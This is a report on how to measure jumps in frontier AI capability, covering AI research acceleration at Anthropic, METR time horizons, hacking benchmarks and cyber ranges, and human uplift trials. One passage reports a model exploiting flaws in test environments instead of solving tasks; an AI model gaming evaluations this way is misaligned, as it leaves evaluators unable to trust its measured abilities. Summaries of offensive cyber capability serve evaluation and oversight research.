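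The weakest reason was that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic looked into them. Sometimes the model had carried out a researcher's plan well but hadn't come up with the idea itself. The company admits that it mostly followed up positive claims, which biases the sample. A model could also speed up research through thousands of small contributions, none of which anybody would call a discovery.

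The main reason for the decision, however, was that the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers in daily use. The Responsible Scaling Officer based that judgement on conversations with staff and on watching the work. METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February, for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic discussed this possibility and called it unlikely by default. It also said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

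### One jump or a faster pace

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic placed it on the AECI in its system card. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, which is within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 wasn't included in the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview.

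This looked like a single jump, perhaps because Mythos was a larger class of model. But nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its successor, so the result doesn't rule out a later effect.

By the autumn there was better evidence of a change of pace. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and analysed its internal data. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end of the April range, 1.86, is much closer to METR's estimate than the high end is.

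Other analyses of the same scores find a smaller change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well, but a jump with no change in slope did not. When METR included models from all developers, its own estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

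The baseline also matters. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, almost exactly the date Ho and colleagues found for the earlier acceleration. Measuring from 2023 would probably give a ratio well above two. Since July 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic's policy has compared progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Meeting the policy's threshold requires the company to observe or expect twice that rate and to find it plausible that AI automation is the reason.

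METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. That gives some outside support to Anthropic's claim that people were behind the gains in Mythos Preview. However, outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

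Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how to describe a number close to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

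METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier that week, the company had stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, no index could have settled when Anthropic crossed a threshold of exactly two, so the decision was bound to require judgement, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose, made that judgement itself.

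### Task length as a second scale

METR has its own way of putting models on a common scale, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model has an even chance of completing. A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model works. METR's contractors usually time themselves on the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tries every task several times. METR (2026) gives the formula it fits to the results:

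p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. They differ mainly in that METR takes difficulty from human times, while the ECI infers it from the models' own scores. METR can also use the curve to calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h.

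The two scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues' capability score explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Hours are easier to picture than index points, but equal multiples of time aren't equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with item response theory and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trigger set at a doubling of the horizon would respond to much smaller gains in ability in the first range than in the second.

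*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest results, which come from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the leading models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

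METR needed the longer tasks because the old ones were too short to measure the best models reliably. The previous suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

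Small choices have large effects near that limit. In March, METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but at just over 7 when it left out publicly available tasks. Most of the drop came from a few research problems on which the model did very well. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. At the current pace, a factor of two is nearly four months of progress, so a model could be several months ahead of trend without anyone being able to show it.

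Cheating can greatly increase the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so the change could be anything from a slight decline to a more than twentyfold gain. METR trusted none of these estimates and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. But a trigger meant to detect departures from the trend can't use the trend as evidence.

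The estimated pace of improvement is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But it would shift the horizons of old and new models in the same direction, so it matters less for a trigger based on the change between models than for a threshold set at a fixed number of hours.

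A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks and to most of the benchmarks in the indices. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

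## Measuring change in hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A computer can check most hacking results, such as whether a model retrieved a hidden string or crashed a program, so testers can compare two versions over hundreds of attempts. But the measured change depends heavily on the test. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, scores didn't change on one well-known test and rose tenfold on another.

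### Capture-the-flag suites

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking exercise. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model solves the task by retrieving the flag. *Cybench* (2024) assembled 40 of these tasks from four competitions for human hackers. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

Competition records show how long the fastest human team took on each task, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a results page from the university's research centre on large AI models, lists early scores for eight models on 40 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

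Cybench also divides each task into subtasks to give partial credit. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved 10% of the full tasks, but scored 37% and 47% on the subtasks. The two models would have looked equally good if judged only on full solutions.

Less than two years later, the test had become too easy to measure further improvement. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks because its infrastructure couldn't support the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of those it ran, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. The test therefore showed no difference between Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling, and Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release.

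The number of tries a model gets also affects how soon models reach the top score on a test. Anthropic's figures are average success rates on single attempts (pass@1). AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) instead describes the Opus 4.6 result as about 100% with 30 tries at each task. If the tries are independent, a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. A model that never fails scores 100%, so a tenfold difference in reliability shrinks to four percentage points.

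The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own CTFs in four tiers of difficulty. Models can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) on the two easier tiers and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on the expert tier. No model could complete a task in that tier before April 2025.

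In a later comparison, which gentic.news reported second-hand, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The difference between Mythos Preview's two reported scores is larger than the difference between the two models. The expert tier still separated both models from GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 48.6%.

AISI also converts results on its self-contained tasks into a time horizon, as METR does for software work, but at 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but AISI couldn't measure well by how much. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so testers couldn't tell from them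 at what task length it starts to fail.

Mythos Preview did this with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit that low so that results stay comparable over the years. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the limit understates both a new model's ability and its gain over an older model. Understating the gain is a serious drawback for a trigger based on change.

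### Tests built from real software flaws

CTF weaknesses are artificial, and the programs around them are usually small. Other tests use flaws from real software that have since been repaired. The largest of those described here, *CyberGym* (2025), has 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The model gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

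The best systems scored about 20% in 2025. Anthropic later reported 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The last two gains look the same, at 16 points each, and 83% seems to leave plenty of room for higher scores.

The benchmark may leave very little room for higher scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95% as the highest possible score. The review suggests that the true ceiling is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. If the ceiling is 95%, the shortfall more than halved, from 28 points for Opus 4.6 to 12 for Mythos Preview. If the ceiling is 85%, it shrank ninefold, from 18 points to 2. The same two scores could therefore represent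 a moderate improvement or a huge one, and nobody knows the ceiling precisely enough to say which.

The older model's score is uncertain too. Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a revised figure that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7. The gain from 74% is nine points, unless the same revision would also have raised Mythos Preview's score.

Crashing a program can prove that it has a flaw, but an attack also needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the program should forbid. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was what worried Anthropic most, and that no public test was hard enough to measure this skill when the model was announced. Anthropic relied on having the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them, which produced vivid examples but no scale of measurement.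 Two harder tests appeared within weeks.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 points per flaw, one for each capability the model demonstrates, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. A program checks every point. Each model gets 300 turns and the same harness.

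Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards got beyond the lower rungs of this ladder. Mythos Preview reached the top on 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of its runs. No other model reached the top in the standard harness, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

The ladder also helps measure weaker models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model in this field with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 never reached the top rung, so it would have scored zero on a test that counted only complete exploits.

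*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader and counts only complete exploits. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model has two hours to turn each flaw into an exploit and retrieve a secret string that it could not otherwise reach. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the exploit used a different flaw. The standard defences were off in the main runs.

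Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The tenfold rise is from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If exploits of other flaws also count, the totals are 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos Preview, about a sixfold rise. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, which would put Mythos Preview at roughly a quarter of what is possible and leave room on the test for several more jumps.

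A low score on such a test needn't mean low ability. Opus 4.7, which came out after Opus 4.6, succeeded on only seven flaws, but it spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It evidently stopped early on many tasks, perhaps because it refused or because the setup didn't suit it. Testers who compare versions should check for early stopping before they attribute a low score to a lack of ability.

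### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps without human help. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The chain has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps fall into nine milestones, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected database. The model can use up to 100 million tokens.

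AISI reports how many attempts at its cyber range succeed and how many steps the model completes on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The two models had scored the same on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks.

A long chain of steps is a sensitive test because small improvements in reliability compound. Suppose a model completes each step with the same probability, and one failure ends the run. At 95% per step, it finishes all 32 steps in 19% of runs. At 98% it finishes 52% of runs, and at 99% it finishes 72%. A test of single steps would score these models at 95%, 98% and 99%, which look almost the same.

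Chaining tasks also requires abilities that separate tasks don't test. The security company Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, built a set of multi-stage scenarios for this reason. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors.

Real steps aren't equally hard, so a gain of six steps is difficult to interpret. The new model may have got past one obstacle and then completed five easy steps behind it. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, illustrates the problem with a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on the ordinary office-computer steps that come before the industrial ones. Their attempts therefore didn't test how well they could attack industrial equipment.

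Counting only completed runs can also mislead by exaggerating the difference between models. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16. They got about equally far on average, but only Kimi K3 would be reported as having solved it.

The table brings together the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with Anthropic's original figure for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym.

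| Test | Unit of score | Limit on each attempt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (35 of 40 tasks) | Tasks solved | Single attempts, averaged | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | Flaws triggered | One attempt | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Flaws taken to the top rung | 300 turns | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Complete exploits | 2 hours | 15 | 157 |
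| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Average steps completed | 100 million tokens | 16 | 22 |

Models quickly got better at The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 runs, a figure AISI later gave as 3 of 10. In May, AISI tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By July, the strongest models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, leaving too few steps to measure another improvement as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

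### Epoch AI's hacking index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were ahead of the trend even at the low end of their intervals, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain. A rule that triggered oversight at a six-month lead would have covered Mythos Preview at the central estimate of seven months, but not at the low end of three.

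Most of the jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). ExploitGym and ExploitBench weren't public when Anthropic announced the model. An index built that week would have relied more on tests that the best models had nearly mastered, and would probably have shown a smaller or less clear jump. The confusion at the time over whether GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview came partly from those tests, according to Epoch AI, and partly from results for an earlier, weaker snapshot of Mythos Preview.

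One input, Mythos Preview's score of 100% on SCONE-bench, looks doubtful. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a set of 405 contracts, but it took this score from the post by Cheng and colleagues, who used an updated version with only 12. If the older models' scores come from the full set, as the description suggests, they aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's.

The index also mixes scoring rules. Most of its tests count single attempts, but SCONE-bench counts a success in any of eight attempts, and OpenAI's own ranges count a success in any of sixteen. Epoch AI had to leave out the Cooling Tower result because AISI had published only the number of completed runs. The gains on ExploitGym and ExploitBench are large however they are counted, so there is still a jump, but these problems limit how precisely anyone can state it in months.

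### Whether models got better at finding flaws

The index mostly measures skill at building exploits. Anthropic had also reported a leap in finding unknown flaws, but Epoch AI considered the evidence for that leap unclear. It had no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws companies reported.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose. Anthropic provided up to $100 million of free use of its models to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. A weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

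Some evidence suggests that it would have. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run several AI tools over their code before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other partners were more impressed, though they had received free access. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

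Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A count of flaws found wouldn't measure these improvements, which matter because people have to check what a model reports.

A trigger needs a comparison in which only the model changes, while the code and budget stay the same. Anthropic has a private test that comes close. Models search for flaws and try to exploit them, and the lowest level of success is a crash. Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5, released in June, in 80%. These results suggest a real but moderate gain from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, which fits Epoch AI's reading. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) offers a public test that could help. It covers 920 real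 flaws in 139 projects and requires the model to find the flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

### Harder ranges and the autumn models

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier to attack than a well-protected network because they have no defensive software or active defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged in April that it therefore couldn't tell from its results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned ranges with stronger defences, including active monitoring and real-time response.

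Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has part of this. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with standard security measures and automated protection on its computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, stresses that the designers planted no route for the model to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Of the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

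The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence of a gain but a poor measurement of its size, because the range was too hard for one model and too easy for the other. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed can place a model between these extremes, but Zero Energy has no fixed list of steps to count because it has no planted route.

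The success rate can't separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra either, but the time and money spent on a successful run can. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Once success is almost certain, a change trigger could measure the resources a successful run uses. Tokens would be a steadier unit than dollars, since companies change their prices.

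AISI warned that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. This weakens the result as evidence of what the models could do to a real company, but it matters less for comparing them, provided all three had the same extra access. AISI also cautioned that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, so the test couldn't show whether the models would avoid detection.

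Active defenders could make ranges difficult again. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack and cut the attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company promotes its own defensive software, so its figures need independent confirmation. Testers would also have to use the same version of the defender for every model they compare. If the defender is an AI system that its makers keep improving, a new attacking model could be much better than the last and still get the same score.

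Harnesses can also change how models rank. In September 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Two tasks in the same work could not separate the models, because one was too easy and the other too hard. Almost every model found a flaw that the testers had planted, and none of the nine frontier models found a genuine unknown flaw in a large software library.

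Searching current software for unknown flaws is a task with no ceiling, and it has produced some of the newest evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase on the company's FrontierCyber evaluation. The model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working exploit for it. Such a result is hard to use for measuring change, because once the database's developers repair the flaw and publish the details, the next model can't be tested on the same problem under the same conditions.

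Of the fixed tests, Cybench no longer separates the leading models, CyberGym barely does, and scores on The Last Ones were close to the maximum by July. ExploitBench and ExploitGym had the most room for higher scores when leading models were last compared on them, in May and July. CyScenarioBench also had room in June, when Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, which may have left much less room. Zero Energy separates the two Astra models by cost, but AISI has not yet run other companies' models on it.

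AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. A company with a change trigger therefore has to prepare harder tests before it needs them. It also has to keep its reference model available, because a new test can measure a gain only if the company also runs the old model on it.

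## Measuring change in what people can do with a model: uplift studies

The hacking tests measure what a model can do on its own. Many harms would also need a person to ask the right questions, judge the answers and do the physical work. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give both the same tasks, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups in success rate, quality of work or time taken. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

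An uplift study measures something closer to real risk than a benchmark does, because a novice may get much less out of a model than its scores suggest. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they use technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models, experts, and models working alone on computer-based biology tests. The models generally did better alone than the novices who used them.

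The same study shows why researchers should report success rates as well as ratios. Its headline result was that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without one. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. A trigger that required accuracy to double would fire on that result, but one that required a rise of 15 percentage points would not.

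### Adding a group with the older model

A change trigger needs to know how much more the new version helps than the old one. Suppose a share C of participants succeed with no model, O with the older version and N with the newer one. The change in uplift is

(N − C) − (O − C) = N − O

When one version's uplift is subtracted from the other's, the score of the group without a model cancels out, so a study can measure the change with only two groups, one for each version. The third group is still useful because it shows whether either version helps at all. The score cancels only if both uplifts are measured against the same group. Two separate studies have different participants, tasks and time limits, so subtracting one uplift from the other mixes those differences with the change in the model.

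Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview was one of the few with all three groups. Twelve biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the improvement over the internet group significant, but said only that the Mythos Preview protocols were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. The best protocol in each model group had two failures.

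Anthropic also showed the result of an earlier trial, in which people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than with Opus 4.6. The two trials had different participants and small groups, and people in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. A trigger based on the difference between the two results would have reflected all of this as well as any change in the model.

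The human trials for Mythos 5, in June, had no group using an older model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to five three-person teams who planned catastrophic scenarios, and compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic didn't list a repeat of the protocol trial.

In another exercise, six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three didn't. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams with one, and Anthropic took this as its strongest sign that the model might be near the higher of its two thresholds for biological weapons. If all six teams had been equally good, a result like this would still have happened one time in five. Because no team used an older model, the exercise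 also couldn't show whether one would have helped the non-specialists just as much.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough public test in biology. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They used a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

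The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high, and different outcomes for one or two participants could have reversed it.

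The secondary results were more favourable to the models, though mostly uncertain:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | 1.42 times the success rate | baseline | 95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62 |

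Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports results for the other tasks. Success at producing the virus was 18% with models and 12% without, but for assembling DNA it was 16% with models and 18% without. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish. The researchers chose the analysis behind the estimate for a typical task after seeing the low completion rates, so that estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome.

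The way participants used the models suggests why the effect was small. In the DNA task the models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice. Practice or a better interface might therefore raise uplift without changing the model, and evaluators in a later trial could mistake the higher uplift for a jump in capability.

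The trial also can't provide a baseline for any one version, because participants could switch freely between models. They also got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. A trial meant for a change trigger would have to assign each person to one version for the whole trial.

The UK's AISI found a much larger effect on a different outcome. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This needn't conflict with the results from Hong and colleagues, whose participants had to carry out the work. But it means that a trigger based on written plans could fire long before one based on laboratory results.

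### Hacking trials

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a comparable trial of hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, divided 157 people equally between working with and without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants tried to complete three chains of linked hacking tasks, and the uplift in completing them was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

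On the easiest chain, completion rose by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. The novices' gain came mostly in the first questions of a chain, much like the early progress in the biology trial. Half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. The biology trial avoided some refusals by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In a comparison between versions, a change in refusals could be mistaken for a change in ability, so both versions should have the same safeguards or none.

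The findings were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the human trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

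This second test wasn't an uplift study, because no novices took part and both the model and the software around it had changed. But it shows that uplift studies are less useful when an agent can do the whole job, because the user's skill then matters little and an automated test comes close to measuring the real risk. People still have to do laboratory work by hand, so human trials are more useful there.

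Models can also help defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) found that 58 participants did better at spotting phishing emails and network intrusions when they worked with a model. A trigger that measured only attackers' gains would miss this benefit.

### What developers measure and what they feel

The best-known trials of AI's effect on productivity involve software developers, whose speed matters to companies watching for AI that accelerates its own development. METR ran the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so every developer worked under both conditions.

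The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, notes that the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

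Comparing the returning developers' result with the original one would suggest that better AI had cut task time by about 31%. METR warns against relying on the follow-up at all. METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger, but can't tell by how much.

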